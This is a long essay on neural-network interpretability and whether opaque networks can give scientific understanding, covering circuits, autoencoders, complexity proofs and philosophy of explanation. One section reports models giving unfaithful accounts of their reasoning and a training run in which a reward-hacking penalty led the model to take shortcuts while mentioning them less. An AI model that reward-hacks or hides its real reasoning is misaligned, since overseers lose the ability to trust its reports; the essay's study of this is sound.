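f₁ equals 1 when exactly one switch is on, and f₂ equals 1 when both are on. Both are easier to interpret than u and v. But f₁ does not correspond to h1, which equals 2 when both switches are on. The penalty is lower for f₁ and f₂ because at most one of them is ever active, whereas h1 and h2 are both active when both switches are on. The features correctly describe the information the layer contains, but they do not show how the network produced it.

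Biologists have applied the method to models of proteins and DNA. In work published in 2025, Elana Simon and James Zou used sparse autoencoders on ESM-2, a model trained to fill in missing amino acids in protein sequences. They found up to 2,548 features per layer that matched known biological concepts, such as binding sites, compared with at most 46 of the model's own units per layer. One feature responded to sequences in which the amino acid glycine recurs at regular intervals. When Simon and Zou increased this feature at one position, the model predicted glycine more strongly at other positions where the pattern required it.

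Garyk Brixi and colleagues found features in Evo 2, a model trained on DNA, that respond to the boundaries between the parts of a gene that a cell keeps and the parts it cuts out. A match with known biology shows that the model contains information about that biology, but not that it uses the information for a particular prediction. Features that match no known biology are harder to judge, because they could reflect undiscovered biology or be produced by the autoencoder.

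Researchers can also intervene in networks used in physics. Rio Fear and colleagues (2025) studied Walrus, a network trained to predict how fluids and similar systems develop. They recorded its activity for two kinds of simulation, such as those with and without vortices, and calculated the difference. They could make such a feature appear in the predicted flow by adding this difference to the network's activity, or remove the feature by subtracting it. This is good evidence that the difference affects the prediction, but it does not show which steps lead from there to the predicted flow.

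### Tracing a circuit

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, explains that features describe activations in isolation, while a circuit describes how several components work together across layers. An alternative to circuits dates from the 1990s, when researchers described some sequence-processing networks as machines that switch between a limited number of states.

Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, developed a way to find circuits in language models. They trained a cross-layer transcoder, which resembles a sparse autoencoder but is trained to reproduce a layer's computation instead of its activity. Each of its features takes its input from one layer and can contribute to the output of that layer and every later one. They replaced the model's layers of hidden units with the transcoder and traced how its features influenced one another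 for a particular text. The result is a graph that leads from the input words to the model's prediction of the next word.

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model from 2024. When asked for the capital of the state that contains Dallas, the model answered "Austin". The graph suggested that the model had first activated features for Texas and then combined them with features for capitals. When the researchers replaced the Texas features with features for California, the answer changed to "Sacramento". There would have been no reason to expect this change if the model had merely memorised that Dallas goes with Austin.

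The method left a lot unexplained. The best transcoder for a smaller test model matched the original model's next word only about half the time. Researchers can correct the difference for a single text by adding the transcoder's errors back in, but those errors are unexplained. The method also takes the attention patterns as given, so it does not explain why the model attends to one word and not another. The researchers reported that their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the texts they tried. Even a text of a few dozen words took a person hours to analyse.

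A transcoder can also produce the right outputs through the wrong steps. Suppose researchers train one on the original XOR network, which calculates h1 − 2·h2. The transcoder is trained to imitate the output, with a penalty for active features. The features max(0, x1 − x2) and max(0, x2 − x1) give the same output as the network with fewer active features than h1 and h2, because neither is active when both switches are on. The penalty therefore favours an explanation in which the network compares the switches, although it actually counts the ones that are on and then corrects the count. Experiments with small logical networks have found a related error, in which a cross-layer transcoder turns a chain of several steps into a sum of single steps.

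Interventions on the original network can expose such errors. In the original XOR network, setting h2 to zero changes the output for (1, 1) from 0 to 2 and leaves the other three outputs unchanged. In a network that did compare the switches, setting either hidden unit to zero would change the output from 1 to 0 for one of the two inputs that should give 1. Altering the hidden units can therefore distinguish the two networks, although their outputs are identical without intervention.

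### Several explanations for one network

It is harder to choose between two explanations of the same network. Suppose a network contains both XOR mechanisms and averages their results:

y = ½·(h1 − 2·h2) + ½·[max(0, x1 − x2) + max(0, x2 − x1)]

Suppose also that any output above 0.25 counts as a 1. Each half alone outputs 0.5 when exactly one switch is on and 0 otherwise, so each reproduces all of the network's answers. A researcher looking for a part that can do this would find at least two, and might report whichever they found first.

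Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, found many such cases in a real XOR network. The network had two hidden layers of three units each, so it was small enough for them to test every possible part. They found 85 circuits that computed XOR perfectly when the rest of the network was removed. They then looked for every way to interpret each circuit's units as logic gates, such as "and" or "or", that was consistent with the units' activity, and found an average of about 536 interpretations per circuit.

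They also worked in the other direction, starting from two algorithms for XOR and looking for groups of units that behaved like the algorithms' intermediate steps. To test a match, they changed an intermediate step in the algorithm, made the corresponding change in the network and compared the outputs. They found 159 perfect matches, with some for each algorithm. Altogether they found more than 45,000 explanations, most of them incompatible with one another.

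As the hidden layers grew from two units to five, the median number of explanations from the first approach rose from 38 to 910,000. Training a network to compute several logic gates at once reduced the number, at least up to four gates. Spare capacity therefore seems to be part of the cause, and it may matter less in networks that have to do many things. But Méloux and colleagues also trained a larger network to distinguish handwritten zeros from ones, and its last few layers alone contained 3,209 circuits that worked.

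Despite these results, there can still be a fact about what an XOR network does. Its weights and every intermediate value are known, and all the explanations are attempts to summarise them. Some of the conflict comes from testing circuits in isolation. In the averaging network, switching off one half while the other is running lowers the output for (1, 0) from 1 to 0.5, which shows that both halves contribute. The complete explanation includes both, and the two partial ones conflict only if each is taken to be complete. Méloux and colleagues similarly suggest requiring an explanation to cover everything the network does internally, with a justification for whatever it leaves out.

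They also ask whether a unique explanation is necessary. Physicists use two formulations of classical mechanics, the Lagrangian and the Hamiltonian, which describe the world in different terms but make the same predictions. A scientist who only wants to predict or control a network could accept any explanation that makes this possible. Someone who wants to know what the network relies on may not need a unique explanation either, since the output depends on both switches in every correct explanation of XOR. The conflict matters most to a scientist who hopes that the network's steps reveal the steps of a natural process.

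In larger networks, researchers cannot list all the explanations, but they can check whether their method keeps finding the same one, and often it does not. According to *Certified Circuits* (2026), replacing the examples used to find a circuit with equivalent ones can produce a substantially different circuit, and one widely used method finds different circuits in language models when researchers paraphrase the prompts. *Certified Circuits* and *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) propose methods with mathematical guarantees. An unstable circuit reflects the choice of examples as much as the network, though a stable circuit can also be wrong.

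### Explanations that may take too long to find

Some explanations may exist but take too long to compute. Barceló and colleagues (2020), in *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity*, studied three questions about a model that answers yes or no from features that are each 0 or 1. They proved how the time needed to answer grows with size for three types of model:

| Question | Decision tree | Weighted sum with a threshold | Network with hidden layers |
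|---|---|---|---|
| What is the smallest change that would flip the answer? | Quick | Quick | Hard |
| What is the smallest set of features that fixes the answer, whatever the others are? | Hard | Quick | Hard |
| If some features are unknown, how many ways of filling them in give a yes? | Quick | Hard | Hard |

"Hard" means that, if a widely believed conjecture in computer science is true, no method can answer quickly for every model of that type. Trying every possible set of features quickly becomes impractical as the number of features grows. With 100 features there are about 10³⁰ sets, and a computer that checked a billion per second would need 40 trillion years.

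Networks are hard because they can contain difficult logic puzzles. Suppose one condition of a puzzle is that x1 is on, x2 is off or x3 is on. The hidden unit max(0, x2 − x1 − x3) equals 1 if this condition fails and 0 if it holds. With one such unit for each condition, an output of

y = max(0, 1 − the sum of the units)

equals 1 only if all the conditions hold. Asking whether any input could turn this network's output into 1 is the same as asking whether the puzzle has a solution. No one knows a fast method that works for all such puzzles.

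Federico Adolfi, Martina Vilas and Todd Wareham published similar proofs for circuits in 2025. They studied many versions of the search for the parts of a network that produce a given behaviour, such as finding the smallest such circuit. Many versions are hard, and many remain hard even if one limits certain properties of the network or accepts an approximate answer, though some more modest versions are not hard. The theorems concern computation time, so they would not limit an intelligence with unlimited computing power, like Laplace's demon.

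They also do not show that a particular trained network is hard to explain. A proof of this kind needs only some difficult cases, and someone designed the puzzle network above to be difficult. Companies routinely solve scheduling problems that are just as hard in the worst case, because real schedules have structure that a program can exploit. The network that adds modulo 113 also had structure, and the researchers could test it on all 12,769 pairs.

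But the rarity of the worst cases in scheduling does not show that they are rare among trained networks. Researchers would need evidence about trained networks, and most of what they have comes from small ones. The table also gives a reason not to equate hardness with opacity. According to *Foundations of Symbolic Languages for Model Interpretability* (2021), some simple questions about decision trees are hard too, including some about cases that would keep their classification whichever single feature changed. Yet a person can easily follow how a small tree reaches its answer.

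### A model's account of itself

Asking a language model how it reached an answer takes only seconds. In 2025, Anthropic checked one such reply by tracing how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. The trace showed two paths. One estimated the sum, and the other worked out that numbers ending in 6 and 9 have a sum ending in 5. Together they gave 95. When asked how it had done this, the model instead described the method taught in school of adding 6 and 9, writing down the 5 and carrying the 1.

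A likely reason is that the model learned to add and to explain addition separately. It learned to explain addition from explanations that people had written, but training also rewarded it for predicting correct sums by whatever method worked. The school method is a correct way to add 36 and 59, so checking the arithmetic would not reveal that the model used a different method. The graph may be incomplete too, but researchers could test it by changing its features and seeing what happened.

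Many newer models write out their reasoning before they answer. This text can affect the answer, because the model bases each word on the words before it, but it can still be misleading. When Anthropic gave Claude a cosine that was too hard for it to calculate, along with a hint about the answer, the model sometimes worked backwards from the hint and wrote down intermediate steps that would lead to it. For an easy square root, however, the researchers found features that corresponded to the steps the model had written.

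Other studies test written reasoning without looking inside the model. Yanda Chen and colleagues gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a professor thinks the answer is C. If the hint changed a model's answer, honest reasoning would mention it. In these cases, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint 25 percent of the time and DeepSeek's R1 39 percent of the time (both models date from early 2025). The test covers only one kind of influence, but the researchers know what that influence was.

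Training can make written reasoning less informative. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026; see also Dragan and Popa, *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, 2026) describes a small training run, which did not produce any released model, in which a penalty for reward hacking accidentally affected the model's written reasoning as well. Reward hacking means earning credit through a shortcut instead of doing the task properly. During the run, words associated with such shortcuts became 61 percent less common in the reasoning, while signs of shortcuts in the solutions became 26 percent more common. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 percent to 36.4 percent.

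In a comparable run where the penalty could no longer affect the reasoning, the model kept mentioning shortcuts about as often as before, so the penalty probably caused the drop in mentions. Even with the penalty, the model still mentioned almost two thirds of its shortcuts at the end, so reading its reasoning remained useful. But anyone who judged the training by the reasoning alone would have thought the problem was shrinking when it was growing.

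Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, points out that an earlier Google model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, had an unusually strong ability to control what it writes in its reasoning. No one knew this when Google released the model because the test for it did not exist yet. When a model has this ability, the absence of a topic from its reasoning is weaker evidence that the topic played no part, though the ability does not show that the model hides anything.

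Scientists can still use a model's explanations of its own behavior as hypotheses to test. If a language model says it flagged a particle collision because of the combined mass of two particles, a physicist can change the angle between them, which changes the mass but not the energies, and ask again. If the answer stays the same over a wide range of masses, the explanation was probably wrong. If the answer changes, the physicist must also rule out that the model was responding to the angle itself, for example by comparing collisions with the same angle but different masses.

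## If we know what a network has learned, do we understand the phenomenon?

Suppose the physicist's tests show that the network flags collisions because two particles have a combined mass near some particular value. The physicist now understands why the network flags them, but may find nothing inside the network that explains why so many real collisions produce that mass. Boge argues that deep learning could open an unprecedented gap between discovering patterns and explaining them.

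### What the numbers stand for

Boge's argument starts from the symbols in a scientific model. In the equation for a weight hanging from a spring in oil, x is the weight's displacement and γ measures friction. A chemist can use the same equation for a concentration swinging around its usual level, and γ then measures whatever damps the swings. In both uses, each symbol stands for something in the world.

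The XOR network also has more than one use. Its inputs can stand for the two switches of a lamp, or for the truth values of "Anna is at home" and "Ben is at home", with 1 for true. In the second case, the output is the truth value of "exactly one of them is at home". Only the meaning of the inputs and the output changes between the two uses. The network gives correct outputs in both, even if nobody assigns a meaning to the weight of −2 on h2.

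If we know what this weight does in the calculation, we can explain the network but not the lamp. Electricians usually run two wires between the switches of a staircase lamp. Each switch connects to one wire or the other, and the lamp lights when both connect to the same wire, so flipping either switch turns the lamp on or off. Nothing in this circuit counts switches or subtracts 2. In the example of Anna and Ben there is no circuit, and the output follows from the meaning of "exactly one".

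Boge distinguishes this lack of meaning from a lack of realism. Schelling's chessboard model leaves out house prices, but it still suggests how segregation could arise, because its squares represent homes and its rule represents a preference about neighbors. If a network's weights don't represent anything, they don't suggest a mechanism, however well the network predicts.

Researchers sometimes find meanings for a network's parts after training, such as the circles in the network that adds modulo 113. Boge replies that a model inside the network exists only once scientists construct it by interpreting the network. This fairly describes who does the work, but it also means that research can supply the missing meaning. The lamp example is a stronger argument, because the network's method differs from the circuit's even after someone has interpreted every weight.

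### From the data to a mechanism

According to Boge, scientists can still use a network to understand a phenomenon if they interpret the data before training, establish what the trained network represents, and use what they already know to connect this to the mechanism behind the data.

The heavy-Higgs test shows how this can work. The data are already energies and momenta, and the labels "signal" and "background" determine what the output means. If half the training events are signal and the network has learned well, its output s estimates the chance that an event is signal. The ratio s/(1 − s) then estimates how much more common such an event is in the signal than in the background, so an output of 0.8 means four times as common. If real data contained more high-scoring events than the background would produce, physicists could connect the surplus to a mechanism, because their theory describes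 how a heavy Higgs boson would decay.

The labels came from that theory, and an unsupervised network has no labels. For example, particle physicists can use an autoencoder, which compresses each event into a few numbers and then rebuilds the event from them. It learns to rebuild common events well, so a large error marks an event as unusual. In a 2020 test that Boge describes, Farina, Nakai and Shih found that such a network could detect anomalies even if its training data contained some, as long as there were not too many.

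A surplus of unusual events would show physicists that something is there, but calling the events unusual does not describe the mechanism behind them. Physicists could try to fit existing theories to the events, or look for a mistake in their account of the background. Boge worries about the case in which both fail. Physicists would then have to interpret the network with the concepts they already have, which might be the wrong ones. New concepts can take a long time to develop. Michael Faraday's idea of magnetic lines of force took about two decades.

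Boge claims only that this is likely when an unsupervised network makes an unexpected discovery in exploratory research and explaining the discovery requires radically new concepts. The need for new concepts accounts for most of the difficulty, since people would struggle to explain such a discovery however they had made it.

### Patterns without explanations

Model-opacity is the lack of an explanation for a pattern that a network has found. Boge and Grünke suspect that it is fundamental, because no known algorithm leads from the pattern to the mechanism. Techniques such as data planing only narrow down the possible explanations, and only within a framework such as quantum field theory, so even Laplace's demon might not find the right one.

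Their example of such a pattern is much older than computers. In 1885 Johann Balmer found that the wavelengths of the visible light from hydrogen obey

λ = B · n²/(n² − 4),

where B is about 364.6 nanometres. Setting n to 3, 4, 5 and 6 gives 656, 486, 434 and 410 nanometres, which match the four visible lines. Balmer had no explanation for this. In 1913 Niels Bohr proposed that the electron in a hydrogen atom can have only the energies −13.6/n² electronvolts, and that it gives off light when it drops from one to another. A drop from level n to level 2 releases

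13.6 · (1/4 − 1/n²)

electronvolts. Wavelength is inversely proportional to energy, so Balmer's formula follows. Bohr could even calculate B from the mass and charge of the electron and other known constants. But the explanation had taken 28 years, and it required an assumption that contradicted the physics of Balmer's time.

Boge and Grünke conclude that model-opacity is a problem for all of science, and they connect it with the philosopher Kyle Stanford's problem of unconceived alternatives. Scientists have often accepted a theory when there was a better one nobody had thought of, and they have no reason to believe they have now thought of every serious candidate. Stanford can imagine "cognitive supercreatures" that would think of them all. Boge and Grünke reply that, without evidence of a method such creatures could follow, we can't rule out that they are impossible.

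There is such a method, at least for theories that can take the form of a computer program. The demon could list all programs in order of length, run them side by side and keep each one whose output matches the data. The list would eventually include theories that no person has conceived, along with endless rivals. For example, adding (n − 3)(n − 4)(n − 5)(n − 6) nanometres to Balmer's formula leaves the four visible lines unchanged but shifts the next one by 24 nanometres. Measuring that line eliminates this rival, but not one that differs only at the line after it. Balmer's formula would itself be one of the shortest programs on the list, although it explains nothing.

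The demon would therefore have plenty of hypotheses. It would still need experiments to choose between them, and a standard for what counts as an explanation. If this is right, model-opacity is fundamental only in the sense that nobody can infer the true explanation from limited data by calculation alone. New data can reduce this opacity, as they do elsewhere in science.

Machine learning adds a difficulty that Bohr did not face. Bohr knew exactly what to explain because Balmer had already written the pattern as a one-line formula. If nobody knows which features a network has learned, theorists do not know what pattern to explain. Removing what-opacity would reveal the pattern, but theorists would still lack an explanation for it, as physicists did in 1885.

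### Orbits without gravity

A network can also predict a pattern almost perfectly without having learned the law that produces it. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) used Newton's laws to simulate 10 million solar systems and trained a transformer with 109 million parameters to predict each planet's next position. Its predictions for new solar systems had an R² above 0.9999, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than always guessing the average.

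Vafa and colleagues then retrained the network to output the force on a planet, giving it only 1 percent of the true forces in our solar system. A network that already tracked the quantities in Newton's law should need few examples, but its predictions were poor. They also retrained it on the strength of the force in 10,000 solar systems and used symbolic regression to find a formula for its answers. Five samples of solar systems produced five different formulas, none of them Newton's. In one, the force was proportional to cos(cos(2.19·m₁)), which does not depend on distance. A comparison model that received the true masses, velocities and relative positions led to Newton's law every time.

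A test with the board game Othello suggests how this can happen. Vafa and colleagues took networks that predicted legal moves and retrained them to reconstruct the whole board. The reconstructed boards often had pieces of the wrong colour but still allowed the same moves as the real ones. The networks had apparently lost some information about the board that they didn't need to predict moves.

*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) traces the failure with gravity to the network's design. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and given every bin an unrelated random code, so the network had to learn which bins were neighbours. It learned this only roughly, and without accurate distances it could not calculate gravity. Liu and colleagues instead used continuous coordinates and added noise during training so that small errors would not build up.

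They also varied how many past positions the network could use. Under Newton's law, two are enough:

**r**(t + Δt) ≈ 2**r**(t) − **r**(t − Δt) − (GM/r³) · **r**(t) · Δt²,

where **r** is the planet's position relative to the sun, r its distance, G the gravitational constant and M the sun's mass. Suppose GM is 1, the time step is 0.2, and a planet on a circular orbit of radius 1 moves from (0.980, −0.199) to (1, 0). The formula puts it next at (0.980, 0.199), which is correct to three decimal places.

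To see what the networks had learned, Liu and colleagues fitted weighted sums of their internal activity to physical quantities. The best fits had roughly these values of R²:

| Quantity | 2 past positions | 100 past positions |
|---|---|---|
| Gravitational force | 0.999 | 0.9 |
| Shape and direction of the orbit's ellipse | 0.9 | 0.998 |

The network with a short memory seems to calculate forces, as Newton did. The one with a long memory seems to fit an ellipse to the past positions and continue it, as Kepler might have done before anyone knew about gravity. The fits behind this interpretation do not prove that the networks use forces or ellipses to make their predictions. If the interpretation is right, though, a scientist who chose the most accurate network would have missed the mechanism, because the network that fits ellipses predicted orbits better than the one that calculates forces.

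Liu and colleagues limited the network to two positions because they knew that Newton's equations need no more, and they looked for forces because they knew that forces matter. They acknowledge that their method requires knowing what to look for. Scientists studying an unexplained phenomenon would not know how to limit the network or which quantities to look for inside it.

### Is opacity the obstacle?

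Sullivan (2022) argues in *Understanding from Machine Learning Models* that the main obstacle to understanding is link uncertainty, a lack of evidence connecting the model to the phenomenon. Schelling's model of segregation works the same way with coins on a board or in any programming language, and nobody needs to follow each coin to understand it. At first the model showed only how segregation could arise from people's preferences about the race of their neighbors. It began to explain real segregation when later studies provided some evidence that people do move because of such preferences.

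Sullivan compares three networks that are about equally opaque. One of them, Deep Patient, learned from the medical records of about 700,000 people and predicted conditions as different as schizophrenia and severe diabetes. Doctors cannot use it to explain why a patient falls ill, because it may partly track doctors' behaviour. For instance, it did poorly on uncomplicated diabetes, perhaps because doctors test for diabetes so routinely that having had a test doesn't help predict the disease.

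Another network recognises skin cancer in photographs. The link here is strong because dermatologists already have extensive evidence connecting a mole's appearance with cancer. Sullivan therefore thinks the network can help doctors understand why a particular mole needs a biopsy.

The link between network and phenomenon is weakest in a 2018 study of photographs from dating websites. Given five pictures each of a gay man and a straight man, a network told them apart 91 percent of the time. For women, the figure was 83 percent. The researchers took this as support for a theory that hormones before birth influence both sexual orientation and the shape of the face. Sullivan objects that many of the features the network tracked were cultural, such as grooming, and that existing evidence counts against the theory.

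The comparison shows that equally opaque networks can differ in how much they help people understand, but it does not show that opacity is harmless. Scientists cannot link a network to a phenomenon without knowing what they are linking. The objection about grooming, for example, depends on knowing something about what the network responded to. Similarly, doctors often put a ruler next to a mole that worries them, so a network for detecting skin cancer might do well in tests by looking for rulers. Such a network would not help people understand skin, no matter how much dermatology they knew.

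Sullivan partly agrees, accepting that a complete black box would prevent understanding and that users need a general idea of what the network responds to, which heatmaps can provide. But heatmaps can mislead, so this condition is harder to meet than it sounds. Link uncertainty and what-opacity are different problems, but scientists often cannot solve the first without making progress on the second.

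### Does the network contain an explanation?

Beisbart, in *Digging deeper with deep learning?*, asks when a scientist who learns from a network that something will happen also understands why. Understanding requires a largely correct explanation, meaning an argument which concludes that the event will happen and contains something like a law, a cause or a mechanism. The scientist must accept this explanation for good reasons and be able to reason with it, for example about what would have happened in slightly different circumstances.

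Networks that forecast the weather usually fail the first condition, as far as anyone can tell. Their forecasts amount to an argument with two premises: today's temperatures and pressures have certain values, and tomorrow's depend on today's in the way the network calculates. Nobody knows whether the second premise contains a law of nature. In a conventional weather simulation, the premises include the equations of fluid motion, because programmers put them there.

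Lemos and colleagues recovered Newton's law of gravitation from a network into which they had built much of Newton's mechanics, so Beisbart calls it a case of "explanation in, explanation out". Beisbart also considers Boge's three steps incomplete. Besides finding an explanation in the network, Beisbart argues, scientists must be able to reason with it themselves, and the network must use it to make its predictions.

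These conditions are strict, but Beisbart allows that scientists can use a network to find an explanation that it does not contain. Knüsel and Baumberger did something similar with a random forest, which they trained to predict global temperatures from the factors that change the Earth's energy balance. The forest reproduced the observed warming when they included the effects of human activity, but not when they left these out. If the forest represents the climate accurately, this is evidence that human activity causes at least part of the warming. Scientists can understand this without reading the trees, because the understanding comes from comparing two runs whose inputs have a known meaning.

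In *Deep Neural Networks, Architectural Constraints, and Scientific Representation*, Kieval doubts that an ordinary network represents its subject at all. On many accounts, scientists who use a model as a representation reason about its parts to draw conclusions about the world. For instance, someone can lower the cooling rate in the coffee program to find out how coffee would cool in a better-insulated cup. Users of an ordinary network only read its output. In 2023 Sullivan argued that networks represent things the way highly simplified models do. Kieval replies that users of a simplified model know what its parts stand for. The word "representation" would mean very little if philosophers loosened its definition until every useful predictor counted as one.

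Kieval makes an exception for networks whose design reflects knowledge of the subject. AlphaFold 2, for example, favours distances between amino acids that obey the triangle inequality. If one amino acid is 5 units from a second, and the second is 4 units from a third, the first and third can be at most 9 units apart. According to Kieval, such constraints give scientists some reason to believe that the network has learned real structure, even if they cannot say what it is. But this is more a reason to trust the network than a way to understand proteins, since the triangle inequality holds for any three objects.

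### What AlphaFold solved

Whether AlphaFold solved the "protein folding problem" depends on which problem is meant. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape. One problem is to predict the shape from the sequence of amino acids, which AlphaFold 2 does for many proteins with an accuracy close to that of experiments. Another is to explain how the chain folds into that shape.

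In 1969 the biologist Cyrus Levinthal pointed out how puzzling protein folding is. If each amino acid in a chain of 100 could take only three positions, the chain would have 3¹⁰⁰, or about 5 × 10⁴⁷, possible shapes. Trying 10 trillion of them per second would take more than 10²⁷ years, yet many proteins fold in less than a second. Something must guide the chain to its final shape. AlphaFold predicts that shape but does not describe how the chain reaches it.

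AlphaFold also uses information that a real chain does not have when it folds. It compares the protein's sequence with those of related proteins, because amino acids that tend to change together in evolution are often neighbours in the folded protein. In this respect it resembles the XOR network, which gives the right answer about a lamp by a method that differs from how the wiring works.

AlphaFold can still be useful for studying how proteins fold. Senior and colleagues applied integrated gradients to the first version, hoping to learn about folding, and found that the network relied on interactions within and between local structures in the protein. Biologists can treat such findings as clues to which parts of a chain matter, but they would need other evidence to learn the order in which the parts come together.

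### Theories written by machines

Boge attributed the gap between discovery and explanation partly to the fact that networks could not put into words the concepts behind the features they had found. Only people could supply those concepts, and Boge did not think science should rely on the right geniuses coming along. AI systems can now propose theories in words and equations. Physicists could give such a system the unusual events that an autoencoder had flagged and ask it to propose a particle that would produce them.

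This weakens the argument considerably. Scientists can test a theory without understanding how a system arrived at it. Anyone can derive Balmer's formula from Bohr's energy levels without knowing how Bohr thought of them, and the derivation would be just as good if a machine had written it.

It does not give scientists a method that is certain to succeed. A system that has learned mainly from human writing may favour the concepts in that writing, so there may be alternatives that neither people nor machines have conceived. A good theory of the phenomenon also does not have to describe what the first network learned. Newton's law explains every orbit in the simulated solar systems, but the network that predicted those orbits had not learned it.

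People also have to be able to use the theory. Suppose the simplest correct account of a disease involves 10,000 interacting quantities. An AI system might write it down and prove that the symptoms follow, and doctors might be able to inspect every step. They would then have a correct explanation, but by Beisbart's standard they would not understand the disease unless they could reason with that explanation themselves.

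## Can science rely on a network that stays opaque?

Doctors who could not reason with a theory of 10,000 quantities might still use it to choose treatments, provided the treatments worked. Humphreys took a similar view of simulations in 2004, writing that because people cannot avoid the need for fast computation, "we must abandon the insistence on epistemic transparency for computational science". Humphreys advised scientists to improve their models by trial and error instead, and to treat the path from the equations to their solutions as a black box. In the passage, which *In defense of reliabilist epistemology* quotes, Humphreys left open what should replace transparency but called the prospects "not hopeless".

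Creel thinks it is premature to give up on transparency. Scientists can often check a result only by looking at how the program produced it, and they can often gain one kind of transparency even when they can't achieve full transparency. But they still have to decide what to believe while they look for it.

### Reliability in place of transparency

Durán and Formanek propose computational reliabilism as a basis for that decision. It adapts process reliabilism, the theory that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that tends to produce true beliefs. Under this theory, people can trust their eyesight without knowing how the retina works. Likewise, a belief that comes from a reliable computation is justified even if nobody could follow the computation.

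Scientists still need grounds for calling a computation reliable, and Durán and Formanek accept four kinds. For the program that simulates cooling coffee, verification and validation test whether it solves its equation correctly (it gives 68.6 degrees after two minutes, and the exact solution is 69.1) and whether its results match thermometer readings from a real cup. Robustness analysis tests whether the result survives changes to the model. Halving the time step, for instance, changes the result only from 68.6 to 68.9. A history of successes and failures shows how well similar programs have performed. Finally, experts know when to expect errors, for example when much of the heat escapes by evaporation.

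Durán has since extended the view from simulations to algorithms in general, but the expert's contribution is harder to transfer to neural networks. A physicist knows the cooling rule in the coffee program and so can say when the program will fail. A trained network usually contains no rule that anyone recognises, so trust in it has to depend more on tests and past performance.

In *Responsible Assessment of Beliefs Based on Computational Results*, Schmidt and Blatt (2026) argue that reliability depends on the user as well as the computation. If a rescue robot's screen shows "door, 100%", an inexperienced user may take this as certain, while a developer who knows the system's limits will look again. They also object that Durán and Formanek do not specify how often a process must be right to count as reliable. Schmidt and Blatt think the required rate should depend on how much harm an error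 could do.

The kind of error matters too. Suppose a network searches a million images for asteroids, only 100 images contain one, and the network correctly classifies 99 percent of the images with asteroids and 99 percent of those without. It finds 99 of the 100 asteroids but also flags 9,999 empty images. Despite the network's high overall accuracy, someone who believes that a flagged image contains an asteroid will be wrong about 99 percent of the time.

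### Finding a hypothesis and justifying it

Scientists don't need to believe a network's outputs if they use them only to decide what to investigate. Duede (2022), in *Deep Learning Opacity in Scientific Discovery*, relies on an old distinction between the context of discovery, in which scientists arrive at a hypothesis, and the context of justification, in which they give reasons for accepting it. A chemist can accept an idea that came from a dream if experiments support it. Duede argues that a network's opacity is also harmless if scientists justify the finding by other means.

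In 2021 Alex Davies and colleagues used a network to study knots, which in mathematics are closed loops in space. Mathematicians describe knots by invariants, quantities that don't change when someone bends the loop without cutting it. Some are geometric, such as the volume of the space around the knot, and others are algebraic, such as a whole number called the signature. Mathematicians had imagined a connection between the two kinds but did not know what it was.

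The researchers trained a network to predict a knot's signature from its geometric invariants. It was right about 78 percent of the time on new knots, where chance would have given 25 percent, so there was probably a connection to find. They then used gradients to measure which inputs mattered most. Three stood out: the real and imaginary parts of a complex number μ, and a number λ, which together describe the geometry close to the knot. The mathematicians combined these into a new quantity, the natural slope:

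slope = Re(λ/μ),

where Re stands for the real part. They conjectured a relation between the slope and the signature, constructed cases that violated it, and corrected it. They finally proved that there is a constant c such that, for every knot in a large class called hyperbolic knots,

|2σ − slope| ≤ c · vol / inj³.

Here σ is the signature, vol is the volume, and inj measures how narrow the space around the knot is at its narrowest. The proof does not mention the network, and a mathematician could check the proof without knowing the network existed.

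Duede's other example is a 2018 aftershock study by Phoebe DeVries and colleagues. They divided the ground into small blocks and trained a network to predict which blocks would have an aftershock between one second and one year after a large earthquake. On the scale used for the heavy-Higgs test, where guessing scores 0.5, the best existing theory scored 0.583 and the network scored 0.85. The network's probabilities around the main shock were largely unrelated to the theory's, which suggested that the theory was missing something.

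The researchers then compared the network's predictions with a series of known physical quantities. Three that geophysicists had not considered relevant accounted for nearly all the variation in the predictions. They were the maximum change in shear stress, the von Mises yield criterion (which engineers use to predict when a material will deform permanently), and a quantity calculated from the components of the stress change. According to Duede, the improved theory is justified because it fits physical principles, helps explain aftershocks and predicts them better than the old theory, so nobody has to show that the network represents any of the three quantities.

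The earthquake example is weaker than the knot example. The researchers picked out the three stress quantities because they matched the network, so the match is not itself evidence that those quantities govern aftershocks. In 2019 Arnaud Mignan and Marco Broccardo showed that a formula with two fitted parameters, based on distance from the fault and how far the fault had slipped, predicted aftershocks as well as the network did. The stress quantities may govern aftershocks, or they may only tend to be large near a fault that has slipped a long way. Geophysicists can investigate which is true without knowing how the network works, as Duede's argument implies, but the network's success does not answer the question.

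The knot study also made some use of transparency, because the gradients showed which inputs the network relied on. Duede replies that the researchers already knew what the inputs meant and could have found the important ones by trying different combinations. This shows that the theorem's justification does not depend on the gradients. But the mathematicians also needed to know where to look for the connection, and an accuracy of 78 percent would only have shown that one existed. Some knowledge of what a network uses can help with discovery even when justification does not require it.

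Duede's defence does not cover cases where the output is itself the finding, as when biologists accept a predicted protein structure without an experiment. It also does not cover a network that selects which particle collisions to discard, because physicists cannot go back to the discarded collisions. They could keep and examine a random sample of the rejected collisions, but then they would be testing the network's reliability.

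### Neither an instrument nor an expert

Duede (2022), in *Instruments, agents, and artificial intelligence*, accepts that scientists can be justified in trusting a network's outputs and asks what justifies that trust. High accuracy on new test cases is not enough, because networks that do equally well on a test can behave differently on inputs outside it. For example, a test of XOR that left out the input (1, 1) could not distinguish the XOR network from one that computes "or".

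Rare events make this worse. The tallest of a million people is only a few percent taller than the tallest of a thousand. But if the chance that an event exceeds size x is 1/x, the largest of a million events is typically about a thousand times larger than the largest of a thousand. A network could therefore pass a test on a thousand such events without having been trained or tested on the largest ones, which matter most.

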